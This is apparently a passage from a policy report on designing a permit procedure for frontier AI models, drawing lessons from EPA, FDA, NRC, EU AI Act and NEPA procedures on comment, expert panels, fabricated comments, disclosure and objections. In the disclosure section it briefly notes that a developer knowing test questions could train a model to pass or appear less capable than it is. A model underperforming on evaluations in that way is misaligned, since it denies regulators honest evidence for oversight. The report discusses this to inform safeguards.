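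Before 2016, when the EPA was short of staff, the public bore the risk of whatever it did not have time to examine. Now companies have to wait instead, and they can lobby Congress for a bigger or more lenient agency. Requiring a finding before release is much safer for a product that nobody can recall, such as an AI model with published weights. A legislature that requires one should set a stronger penalty for lateness than a small refund.

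### Tacit approval of AI tests in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats silence as consent for a smaller and more reversible step, which is testing a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. An example is a trial of hiring software on actual applicants. Article 60 covers these tests for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, but not for practices that it bans. The provider must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the law treats both the test and the plan as approved.

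In countries whose national law does not provide for tacit approval, the provider must instead wait for an actual authorisation. The Act sets no separate deadline for that case, so a company testing the same system in two countries might be free to start in one after a month and still be waiting in the other.

Several conditions limit the risks when an authority does not respond. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Police tests do not need consent where asking for it would defeat their purpose, but they must not harm the people concerned. Qualified staff must oversee every test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.

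After the 30 days, the authority can still demand information, inspect without warning, and suspend or end a test. The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage caused during the test. These safeguards suit a trial of hiring software fairly well, because an employer can ignore a bad score and reconsider the applicant. They work less well when the harm is immediate, or when the people affected don't notice that a decision about them was wrong. An authority with few staff could reasonably read the plans for tests with those risks first and let the 30 days run out on the rest.

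## Public comment and outside expert advice

An agency's reviewers can miss a danger because they lack time or because nobody on the staff knows about it. A permit law can let outsiders point it out through public comment or through an advisory panel, where specialists chosen by the agency answer its questions. Either method may improve a decision or may only make people more willing to accept it, and researchers have measured acceptance far more often than safety.

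### Designing a comment stage

The agency can invite comments on the application or on its draft decision. Comments on the application arrive during the technical review, so they add few or no days. But outsiders don't yet know what worries the reviewers and may spend effort on points that staff have already settled. A draft decision shows them the proposed conditions and the reasons, which makes errors easier to find. But it is ready only after most of the technical review, so the comment period and the time needed to answer comments lengthen the procedure. In the break-even test, commenting on the draft probably gives a larger Δs than commenting on the application, and almost certainly a larger Δd.

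The EPA takes public comments on draft permits. Its general procedure for permits (eCFR, title 40, Part 124) covers hazardous waste sites, underground injection wells, discharges into water and large new sources of air pollution. Once an application is complete, the official in charge makes a tentative decision. If it is favourable, staff write a draft permit with all the proposed conditions, timetables and monitoring duties. A tentative refusal goes through the same steps, so the public can also argue against a refusal.

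For major facilities, and for any draft permit that attracts wide public interest, staff add a fact sheet with the main facts and the legal, methodological and policy questions they considered. The public can also read the record behind the draft, including the application and the applicant's supporting data. The EPA notifies other agencies, local governments and everyone on its mailing list, and it must advertise hazardous waste permits in a local newspaper and on local radio. People then have at least 30 days to comment, or 45 for hazardous waste permits. Officials must hold a public hearing if the number of requests shows significant interest. For hazardous waste permits, they must hold one if they receive even a single written objection with a request for a hearing.

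Other provisions keep the stage from dragging on. Before the comment period closes, everyone, including the applicant, must raise all the issues they could reasonably have found and supply their evidence. Anyone who holds an argument back generally can't use it in an appeal. If the comments raise substantial new questions, the EPA can reopen the period for those questions only. When it expects a dispute, it can order a more structured exchange, in which all sides have at least 60 days to file their evidence and at least 20 more to answer each other.

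When it issues its final decision, the EPA must list and explain any changes from the draft and briefly answer every significant comment. The permit normally takes effect 30 days later, or immediately if no comment asked for a change. This stage therefore takes about a month for an uncontested permit and at least two months for a contested one, plus the time staff need to write the answers.

The duty to answer is probably the most valuable part of this procedure for an AI permit. Without it, staff could file comments without reading them, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not otherwise require an agency to explain an approval. The notice provisions would transfer less well, because a model that people use everywhere has no neighbours to notify. An AI agency could instead keep a list of hospitals, infrastructure operators and security researchers who want notice of new applications.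 It could also publish a public version of each application on the day it accepts the application. Commenters would then already know the application when the draft appeared, so the agency could reasonably give them less than 30 days.

### What comment changes in single projects

There is little direct evidence on how often comments change an individual permit. Most research concerns general rules or environmental planning. In comments to the White House budget office, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, wrote that public participation also serves an important purpose in permitting. ACUS said it was still studying participation in individual decisions.

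The broadest review is a 2008 National Research Council report on environmental decisions. One of its chapters, *The Effects of Public Participation*, concludes that participation is associated with better results on average, but sometimes produces worse results than a less participatory process would have. The council judged results by the quality of decisions, their legitimacy, and what participants and agencies learned. It warned that people who study participation tend to favour it, which may bias the literature.

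These results need to be kept apart because public participation can make a decision more acceptable without changing it, as one experiment in the review shows. A researcher gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Some heard that experts had planned the mission, and others that experts and the public had contributed equally. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly.

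Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford carried out the largest comparison that the council reviewed. They sorted 239 published case studies by how intensive the process was, from public meetings and hearings, through advisory committees, to negotiation and mediation. They rated under a quarter of the meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with over 90% of the negotiations and mediations. But the substantive quality of the decision was only one of the five goals they used to judge success. The others were reflecting public values, resolving conflict, building trust and educating the public. They also noted that intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving out participants or avoiding difficult issues.

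In a separate paper on the same cases, Beierle looked only at quality and found little reason to fear that involving outsiders leads to bad decisions. However, the cases came from published reports, whose writers may have preferred to describe successes. Many cases also involved months of discussion, so the results may not apply to a 30-day period for written comments, which is a much weaker form of participation.

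Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa tested written comment more directly in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?* (2019). They collected the draft environmental impact statement, the public comments and the final statement for 27 water and energy projects in California. They then used software to sort the sentences in each document into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change. If agencies had acted on the comments, the final statements should have given more space to the subjects the public cared about. They found no substantive change in emphasis between the draft and final statements.

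The method could miss important changes. An agency might halve the size of a reservoir or add a fish ladder without altering the share of text about water or wildlife. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the breadth of attention, not its depth. They also left out appendices, where agencies often print their replies to comments. The result counts against the claim that comments routinely redirect a review, but it doesn't rule out useful corrections to particular conditions. Those corrections matter most for an AI permit. A security researcher who shows that a safeguard fails could lead the agency to change one condition and leave the rest of the decision as it was.

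### What comment changes in rules

Research on rules has found clearer effects, but they mostly favour business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, is the study of forty rules that Bagley cites. It compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes that agencies made between the proposed and final versions, and only business commenters appeared to get the changes they wanted. This may be because of political pressure, or because companies more often sent detailed evidence about costs and technical problems. Either way, a few well-prepared comments probably counted for more than many short ones.

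The National Research Council also reviewed a comparison of eight negotiated EPA rules, whose text interested groups worked on together, with six that went through the ordinary process. Participants rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. The two kinds of rules ended up in court equally often.

Business influence would work differently in a permit case. The applicant already meets with the reviewers and answers their questions, so it gains little from a comment period, while its rivals and customers gain more. A rival laboratory may know better than the agency how a particular test can fail, but it also has a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. An agency can deal with this by checking the evidence itself and requiring commenters to disclose who pays them.

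### How much time comment takes

The minimum public comment period is a small part of the time taken by US environmental reviews, the usual example of public involvement causing delays. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, found that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. According to *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft. That minimum is about 4% of the median review time.

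Public comment takes longer than the comment window itself, because staff then have to read the comments, answer them and revise the document. In the council's figures, roughly a third of the total time fell between the draft and final statements. But agencies also do other work in that period, such as further studies and consultation with other departments, so comment accounts for somewhere between 4% and a third of the total. More than half the time passed before the public saw a draft. Some of that time went into making the draft long enough to survive a lawsuit, a delay due more to legal challenge than to comment. The drafts that Ulibarri and colleagues studied had a median length of 475 pages, excluding appendices.

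Congress set a two-year limit for environmental impact statements in 2023. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, and several departments then made public comment on drafts optional. Researchers may eventually be able to supply some of the missing evidence about public comment by comparing projects whose drafts went out for comment with similar ones whose drafts did not. But agencies will probably publish drafts for their more controversial projects, which would complicate the comparison.

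### Expert panels

An advisory committee gives the agency fewer opinions than public comment does, but from better-informed people. The FDA sends some drug applications to a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. The company and FDA staff each present their analysis, members of the public may speak, and the committee votes on questions the FDA has written. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. It usually schedules the meeting within the normal review period, so a committee need not delay the decision, although preparing for the meeting takes reviewers' time.

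Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) compared committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The agency departed from 22% of the recommendations and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases, so it was more lenient in only about one case in 18 overall. Daval and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) found that the FDA approved 97% of new drugs that received a favourable vote and about a third of those that received an unfavourable one.

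High agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions doesn't show that committees change those decisions. The committee and the agency read the same evidence, so they might have agreed anyway. The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer and how to word the questions. An effect is most likely to show up in cases where staff leaned one way before the meeting and the agency went the other way after it, but comparing votes with final decisions can't identify those cases.

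Much less is known about safety when the FDA overrules a committee, and the small number of cases makes it hard to study. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the FDA was more lenient than its committee perhaps 20 times in eight years. In the FDA staff's study of 219 drugs, about 5% were withdrawn for safety reasons. At that rate, we would expect one withdrawal among 20 drugs, so even twice the risk would be almost impossible to detect.

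The best-known recent dispute was mainly about whether aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it did. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2024 for commercial reasons. The committee's vote still gave doctors and insurers a public reason to be cautious. An AI agency could get the same benefit if it published its panel's vote and had to explain any approval that went against it.

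Recruiting such a panel would be harder for AI because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to work there. Excluding all of them could leave the panel without the skills it needs. One option is to let people with these ties testify and answer questions but not vote. The panel should meet before staff settle on a decision. The deadline studies showed that the FDA consulted committees less often once it had to decide on time, so the permit law may need to specify which applications must go to a panel.

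### Mass and fabricated comments

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that the average number of comments on federal rules published on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for them, rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few controversial proposals attract huge organised campaigns, and such campaigns have become more common. The number of rules did not drive the increase. Federal law doesn't require agencies to give weight to the number of comments, but journalists and politicians often treat it as a measure of public opinion.

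The number of public comments shown on Regulations.gov has been easy to falsify. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that figure to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this on one proposal, and the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true figure was a little over 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, has since removed the question from the form.

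Large-scale fabrication of public comments predates generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their knowledge. One college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million comments under invented names. The attorney general later fined companies involved in the industry campaign. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) argues that the penalty was far too small.

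Fake responses can reverse the apparent result of a consultation. In 2023, the UK government consulted the public on plans to restrict smoking and vaping and received 118,756 responses. Its checks flagged 90,835 of them as fraudulent. Almost all of these came from bots opposing limits on disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). After officials removed the fraudulent responses, four in five remaining respondents supported the limits. The checks worked in this case, partly because the bots concentrated on one question and gave similar answers.

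AI tools make such patterns harder to spot because they can word every message differently. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 to reject fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the proposal would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, had generated more than 20,000 messages against it. Staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, and three said they had not written.

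It is unclear how much this campaign used AI, or whether it decided the vote. CiviClick denies sending messages without consent or using AI to fabricate them. Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carries a *Los Angeles Times* report, quotes insiders who thought the messages almost certainly influenced the board. It also describes other pressures, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and opposition from almost 40 local governments.

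In response, the air agency is considering a check that each commenter is human, and a California bill, SB 1159, would let public bodies ignore AI-generated comments. The Sierra Club, which supported the fees and is a party to the dispute, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that state lawmakers have also asked the attorney general to investigate. At the federal level, a Bloomberg investigation found comments on a retirement savings rule in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). In April 2026, the Administrative Conference started a project on processing comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and it asked for the public's views in October.

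These campaigns mostly targeted general rules, where public opinion is a legitimate consideration. A permit decision should depend more on evidence about one system, so an agency can protect itself by ignoring the number of comments. Staff would group comments by argument and answer each argument once, so a thousand copies of the same complaint would take little more work than one.

The greater danger for a permit agency is a flood of different, technical-sounding objections, each of which might need an answer. An applicant's rival could use an AI model to write hundreds overnight. The agency could require each objection to identify the part of the file it disputes and the evidence for it, and use software to find duplicates. Banning comments written by AI would be a mistake, because many people use AI to help them write, and a comment that shows how to reproduce a dangerous failure is valuable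 even if AI wrote it. Strict identity checks could also deter an employee who knows that a developer hid a bad test result but will speak only anonymously. A trusted office could verify the employee's identity and pass on the comment without the name.

### What an agency can publish about a dangerous model

People can comment only on what they can read, and disclosure is the part of the EPA's procedure that is hardest to copy for AI. The EPA's public notices must state that all the data submitted by the applicant is available in the record. For water pollution permits, federal rules also bar companies from claiming confidentiality for the application or for data on what they discharge. A permit file on a frontier model could contain instructions for obtaining help with a biological weapon, working methods of defeating the model's safeguards, or a description of how the developer guards the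 weights. Publishing these could cause the harm that the permit is meant to prevent.

Test questions are also sensitive because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, or to appear less capable than it is. Under the current US review scheme, officials share the classified threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the executive order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for models under review. These reasons justify withholding questions and scores but not the procedure itself, so by keeping its framework unpublished, the administration withholds much more than they require.

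Companies may also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. OpenAI's blueprint would allow redactions to protect "security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". The Institute for Security and Technology objects that these categories could cover almost anything, and that the developer would decide what to withhold. The institute recommends a fixed list of what each report must contain, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a complete copy filed confidentially with a regulator. The complete copy is the most useful of these, because it lets officials check whether the public version is misleading.

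The table gives one possible division of an AI permit file.

| Part of the file | Published with the draft decision | Only for cleared reviewers | When the agency could release more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Hazards tested, who tested them, and a plain statement of the result | Prompts, transcripts and methods that drew out the ability | When the information no longer gives an attacker meaningful help |
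| Thresholds | What the threshold measures and whether the model crossed it | Exact scores and test questions | When the agency retires the test |
| Safeguards | Types of safeguard, hours of testing and a general failure rate | Attacks that worked | After the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Security of the weights | The standard applied and who checked it | Layout of the systems and known weaknesses | Possibly never |
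| Trade secrets | A list of what the agency withheld and why | The withheld material | When the developer's claim expires |

A public summary lets outsiders notice missing hazards, unsuitable conditions and weak reasoning. For example, a biologist who hasn't seen the prompts could still point out that the tests covered viruses but not toxins. However, a summary doesn't let outsiders check whether the tests were done well. If it reports that a model gave "no meaningful help" to an attacker, readers have to trust whoever decided what counts as meaningful.

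Cleared reviewers can check this if the agency lets them read the full file and question the testers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets outsiders who may want to contest a reactor licence apply for access to protected security information, which they can get if they show that they need it and pass a background check. Clearance takes time, so an AI agency would have to approve a pool of reviewers before any application arrived. It should choose some of them from lists supplied by universities and public interest groups, because an agency that picks all its own critics is likely to pick mild ones. The reviewers could then publish a short opinion on whether the summary is fair and whether they agree with the decision, without revealing the details.

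A dispute over bird flu research shows what happens when no such pool exists. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from studies that had made the H5N1 virus spread between ferrets. The plan was to give the full details only to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government had no workable system to do this. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year.

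Releasing test reports after a delay can help the agency improve without exposing current weaknesses. Once a developer has fixed a fault, outsiders can examine the old reports and judge whether the reviewers should have caught it. Their findings can lead the agency to amend the permit or change its tests for the next applicant, but they come too late to influence the original approval. This limitation matters most for open-weight models, so cleared reviewers need to see the full file for those models before the agency decides.

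## Third-party objections, hearings and court challenges

An agency only has to reply to a comment that points out a flaw in a draft permit. A third-party objection requires a ruling from the agency or a court, which can change or cancel the permit. Outsiders can use objections to get a wrongful approval corrected, but competitors can also use them to delay a rival's product. A permit law has to allow these corrections without encouraging such delays.

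### What makes an objection right strong or weak

A legislature that creates a right to object has at least seven choices to make.

| Choice | Weaker right | Stronger right |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Only people who can prove a direct injury | Anyone |
| Stage | After the permit takes effect | Before the agency decides |
| Detail required | A specific legal fault, with evidence, that the objector already raised in comments | A general statement of concern |
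| Who rules | The office that issued the permit | An independent tribunal or court |
| Time limit for the ruling | None | Short, with a penalty for lateness |
| The permit in the meantime | Remains in force | Has no effect until the ruling |
| Remedy | The agency explains itself better | New conditions, or cancellation |

Delay depends most on whether an objection suspends the permit. If suspension is automatic (an "automatic stay"), even a hopeless objection holds up deployment for the weeks it takes to dismiss. Without a stay, an objector gains much less from a weak claim, but a dangerous product remains on the market until the ruling. A late ruling therefore hurts the applicant if there is a stay and the objector if there isn't. US courts usually decide on a stay case by case, considering how likely the objector is to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and how a stay would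 affect other people and the public.

Requiring objectors to give details is an easy way to screen out empty complaints. But it favours those who can afford lawyers, and it's only fair if objectors could read the relevant parts of the permit file.

### Petitions against air pollution permits

Title V of the Clean Air Act requires large sources of air pollution to hold an operating permit that collects all their pollution limits in one document. A state or local agency usually issues it, but the EPA can object. If the EPA doesn't, anyone may ask it to.

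The state agency publishes a draft and takes comments for 30 days, then sends the proposed permit to the EPA, which has 45 days to review it. If the EPA raises no objection, the public has another 60 days to file a petition, as the EPA's *Title V Petitions* explains. Petitioners can generally raise only points that someone made during the comment period, unless it was impracticable to do so or the problem arose later. The EPA allows petitions because these permits are often complex and its own review is short, so it may overlook a fault.

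The statute, printed beside *42 USC 7661e* in the U.S. Code, gives the head of the EPA 60 days to rule on a petition and forbids them to delegate the decision. They must object if the petitioner demonstrates that the permit breaks the Act's requirements. A petition doesn't suspend a permit that the state has already issued. After an objection, the state has 90 days to submit a corrected permit. If it doesn't, the EPA itself issues or refuses the permit. A petitioner who loses can challenge the denial in court. If every step took the full time allowed, the state would submit a corrected permit about 285 days after the comment period began, plus the time it needed to answer comments.

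The EPA's *Revisions to the Petition Provisions of the Title V Permitting Program* (2020) set a fixed format for petitions. Each claim must identify the faulty part of the permit, the requirement it breaks, where the issue came up in the comments, and why the state's answer was inadequate. An outsider can prove some errors from the file in a few sentences, as in the EPA's example of a state that admits a limit on fine particles is wrong and promises to correct it, but then issues the permit with a wrong figure.

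The EPA rarely rules on time. In 2016 the National Law Review reported that it routinely missed the 60-day deadline and had a sizeable backlog. The EPA's *Title V Petition Database* lists 32 petitions filed in 2024. By about May 2025, the agency had granted 12 in part and denied seven, one petitioner had withdrawn, and 12 petitions were still pending. The 19 rulings took a median of 132 days, and the fastest took 83.

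Petitioners therefore won something in 12 of the 19 decided cases (63%), a much higher rate than in the drug petitions and environmental lawsuits discussed below. It's unclear how much pollution this prevented. Some successful objections only require a state to explain itself better, and the 2020 rule aimed partly to reduce the number of petitions that succeed because of an incomplete record. The outcome may also depend on who runs the EPA. Only one of the 19 rulings came after the administration changed in January 2025, and it was a denial.

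Permit disputes can last more than a year. In April 2024 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, petitioned against the permit for HighPoint's Equus Farms facility in Colorado, and the EPA granted part of the petition that July. The group petitioned again in June 2025. The EPA denied that petition in December and gave the group until 11 May 2026 to go to court, according to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Operating Permit Program* (2026). The same group filed 16 of the 21 petitions that the database lists for January to May 2025, all about Colorado sites. Other petitioners included the Harris County Attorney's Office in Texas, 16 individuals who objected to a New Hampshire waste site, and U.S. Steel, which challenged the permits for two of its own plants.

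In May 2026 the EPA advised states to run the comment period at the same time as its 45-day review where possible. If significant comments arrive, the state must still answer them and resubmit the permit, but the EPA says it should then review only what has changed (Harvard EELP's *EPA Issued Title V Guidance to Expedite Permitting* (2026)). The time for petitions stays the same (Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*). Running the two periods together saves up to 30 days on an uncontested permit without reducing anyone's right to object.

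### Contested hearings on nuclear licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives objectors a process closer to a trial. After it accepts an application, it announces an opportunity to request a hearing. A petitioner has to show a personal stake, which the NRC generally presumes for people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. The petitioner must also submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific dispute with the application over a point that could affect the outcome, backed by facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit the contention. If it does, the parties exchange documents and present evidence, and the board issues a decision. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

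These cases have often taken years. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to finish hearings within two years of accepting an application, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directs it to complete licensing in 12 to 18 months (NEI Magazine). The NRC responded with a new hearing rule, in force since 3 December 2026. The most important change is when hearings start. They used to wait until staff had finished their technical review, but now start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

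The rule also sorts cases into three tracks. The figures below come from *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors.

| Track | Typical case | Days to request a hearing | Days for the board to decide admitted issues | Target for completion, in days after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an approved design | 60 | 135 | 262 |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 | 110 | 217 |
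| Expedited | Small increases in a reactor's power | 30 | – | 147–162 |

Boards can extend their decision deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". The targets seem to exclude appeals, since the NRC expects most cases to take about a year. The rule doesn't change who may object, the standard a contention must meet or how safe a reactor must be. The NRC also wanted petitioners to submit more of their case at the start, but after the comment period it dropped that idea and added 10 to 20 days to several deadlines.

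In the break-even test, holding the hearing during the technical review reduces Δd, the days the step adds. It may also reduce Δs, the added chance of catching a problem, because objectors must argue before they see the staff's finished safety analysis. The rule lets a board wait if the staff can't yet take a position, which should help in the hardest cases. The shorter filing periods could do more damage, because a local group that has 30 days to find an engineer, read an application and write a contention may miss the deadline.

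The direct cost of hearings is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Gayed reports the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) estimate that 15 proceedings a year will draw a hearing request, that it will grant requests in about 60% of them, and that about a third will reach an evidentiary hearing. Yearly spending by applicants, petitioners and the NRC should fall from $59.9 million to $46.5 million, or from about $4 million to $3.1 million per proceeding. At the lower figure, hearings would cover their direct cost if one proceeding in 50 averted a loss of $155 million. A serious reactor accident would cost far more. But the calculation leaves out the cost of delay, which for a large power plant could easily exceed the legal fees.

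The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing for certain licences even when nobody objects. The NRC long used these hearings to confirm that its staff had done an adequate review, but it said in a June 2026 policy statement that the Act had never required this practice (NRC (2026)). The new policy emphasises early public participation and simpler procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The change probably weakens a check on the staff's review that came late in the process and didn't depend on an outsider having the money to object.

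### Drug makers' petitions against generic rivals

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to delay or reject a drug. Consumer groups use these petitions to raise safety concerns, but brand-name drug companies also use them against generic versions of their own products. For a drug with billions of dollars in annual sales, a few more months without competition can be worth hundreds of millions, far more than a petition costs to write.

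Law professor Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that from 2011 to 2015 the FDA denied 92% of petitions against generics awaiting approval, as *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* reports. Carrier and another co-author had earlier put the denial rate at 81% for 2001 to 2010. They also found that brand-name companies filed 68% of the petitions in their study, and that more than three-quarters of those companies' petitions targeted generics.

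The FDA's own count looks less one-sided. Of the 124 petitions it resolved from 2008 to 2013 under a special procedure for such cases, it denied 67%, granted 6% and partly granted 25%, according to RAPS's *FDA Cracking Down on Attempts to Delay Entry*. The two counts cover different years and somewhat different petitions. A partial grant may also mean very little, for example if the FDA agrees to apply a standard it would have applied anyway.

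A high denial rate alone doesn't prove abuse, since an honest petitioner can be wrong. Late filing is stronger evidence, because a company with a genuine safety concern about a generic would normally have reason to raise it earlier. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) found that companies were filing petitions late in the approval process, as a last attempt to keep competitors out. A University of California study put the cost to society of four "baseless" petitions at $1.9 billion, including $782 million for government health programmes (Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023)). That estimate assumes the petitions caused the delay, but a petition causes no delay if the FDA isn't yet ready to approve the generic.

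Congress tried to fix the problem in 2007 by requiring the FDA to answer certain petitions within 180 days, later cut to 150. The FDA also may not delay approval of a generic because of a petition unless it finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. Total petitions still rose from an average of 27 a year to 34, and brand-name companies' petitions against generics rose from nine to 16. A deadline limits how much time one petition can gain, but it doesn't penalize a company for filing a bad one. It could even make delay easier to plan, because the company knows when the answer is due.

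### Environmental lawsuits and the *Seven County* ruling

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), opponents of a project can argue in court that the agency studied its effects badly, but not that the project is too harmful. A court that finds the study inadequate usually sends it back to the agency and may halt the project in the meantime.

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, has produced the most widely cited counts of these cases. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covered 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and concluded that the lawsuits overwhelmingly function as a form of delay. Agencies won about 80% of them, according to NAM's *NEPA Case Pile-Up Shows Need for Reform*, a summary by a manufacturers' association. The institute's later report, *The Procedural Hangover*, added trial courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. In 26%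 of the rulings, a judge found a legal flaw and told the agency to redo or revise its analysis. The median project spent one year and seven months in litigation, and 7% spent more than six years. For energy projects, the median time from final approval to the last court ruling was three years.

A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop a project, so the length of a case doesn't show how much delay it caused. In the report's main example, the US Forest Service completed a plan in 2012 to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce fire risk. An environmental group sued in 2013, and in February 2017 a judge found that the agency had not looked hard enough at the effects on the northern spotted owl and halted the work. The agency supplied the missing analysis, and the judge lifted the order in March 2018. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site before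 the work had begun in earnest. The order had been in force for only 13 months, and more than two years passed between its end and the fire. Fear of losing the appeal, which lasted until June 2019, may explain some of that gap, but the lawsuit probably doesn't explain all of it.

Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) objects that the later report leaves out projects that nobody challenged, as well as many cases that settled or never produced a published ruling. Those cases may have ended faster, so the typical lawsuit could be shorter than the report suggests.

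Over one 13-year period, opponents sued over about one in 450 decisions under the Act, but that figure includes tens of thousands of minor decisions. Forest Policy Pub's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes the researchers Bennon and Wilson, who call such averages "underwhelming" as a guide to infrastructure. Breakthrough also found that full environmental impact statements, which agencies write for the largest projects, made up 1% of reviews but 37% of trial court rulings and 42% of appeals court rulings. Frontier models are few, valuable and controversial, so their permits would probably attract lawsuits at a rate closer to that of large energy projects.

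In May 2025 the Supreme Court made these lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board had approved it after a review thousands of pages long. An appeals court struck down the approval because the board had not fully examined the effects of more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court without dissent. It held that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and how deeply, and that the agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects. It added that a flawed study doesn't necessarily justify cancelling an approval if there is no reason to think a better study would have changed the agency's decision.

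Under that last point, a gap in the paperwork matters only if filling it might change the result, which brings the remedy closer to the purpose of an objection. But it is hard to know in advance what a missing study would have found. The ruling also interprets only NEPA, which sets no standard for how much harm is acceptable. If an AI permit law set such a standard, objectors could argue that the model failed to meet it, and courts would have to decide how much to defer to the agency on that question.

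### Errors that objectors have caught

Some of the most direct testimony that objectors improve safety comes from nuclear licensing. In a 1974 decision on the River Bend plant in Louisiana, an appeal board wrote that public participation had often helped, and that objectors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards later examined. In 1981 the chief judge of the licensing boards told a commissioner that staff and applicants did more careful work when they knew they would have to defend it in public. These judges saw many cases firsthand, but they were also describing the value of their own institution.

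In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality checks on contractors' work, an issue that local objectors had pressed. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence. The company carried out further inspections, and the licensing board authorised the licence that October. The objectors forced a check that might not otherwise have happened, and the delay lasted months. But because the plant eventually got its licence, we can't tell from this case whether the original work was dangerous or only badly documented.

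In *Sweden v Commission*, Sweden successfully challenged an authorisation granted under EU chemicals law. That law bans certain hazardous substances unless the European Commission authorises a particular use. For some substances, the Commission may do this only if the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. In September 2016 it authorised several uses of two lead-based pigments in products such as industrial paint and road markings. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were unavailable. Other manufacturers had told the authorities that substitutes existed. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

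The Commission had approved the pigments without resolving doubts about a legal requirement. A court could recognise this error without deciding how dangerous the pigments were. An AI permit law could similarly list findings that officials must make before approval, such as that independent testers had examined the final version of the model, which would give objectors something definite to check. The pigment challenge was slow, however. The authorisation stayed in force for two and a half years before the first ruling, because a lawsuit in the EU courts doesn't suspend a decision unless a judge orders it.

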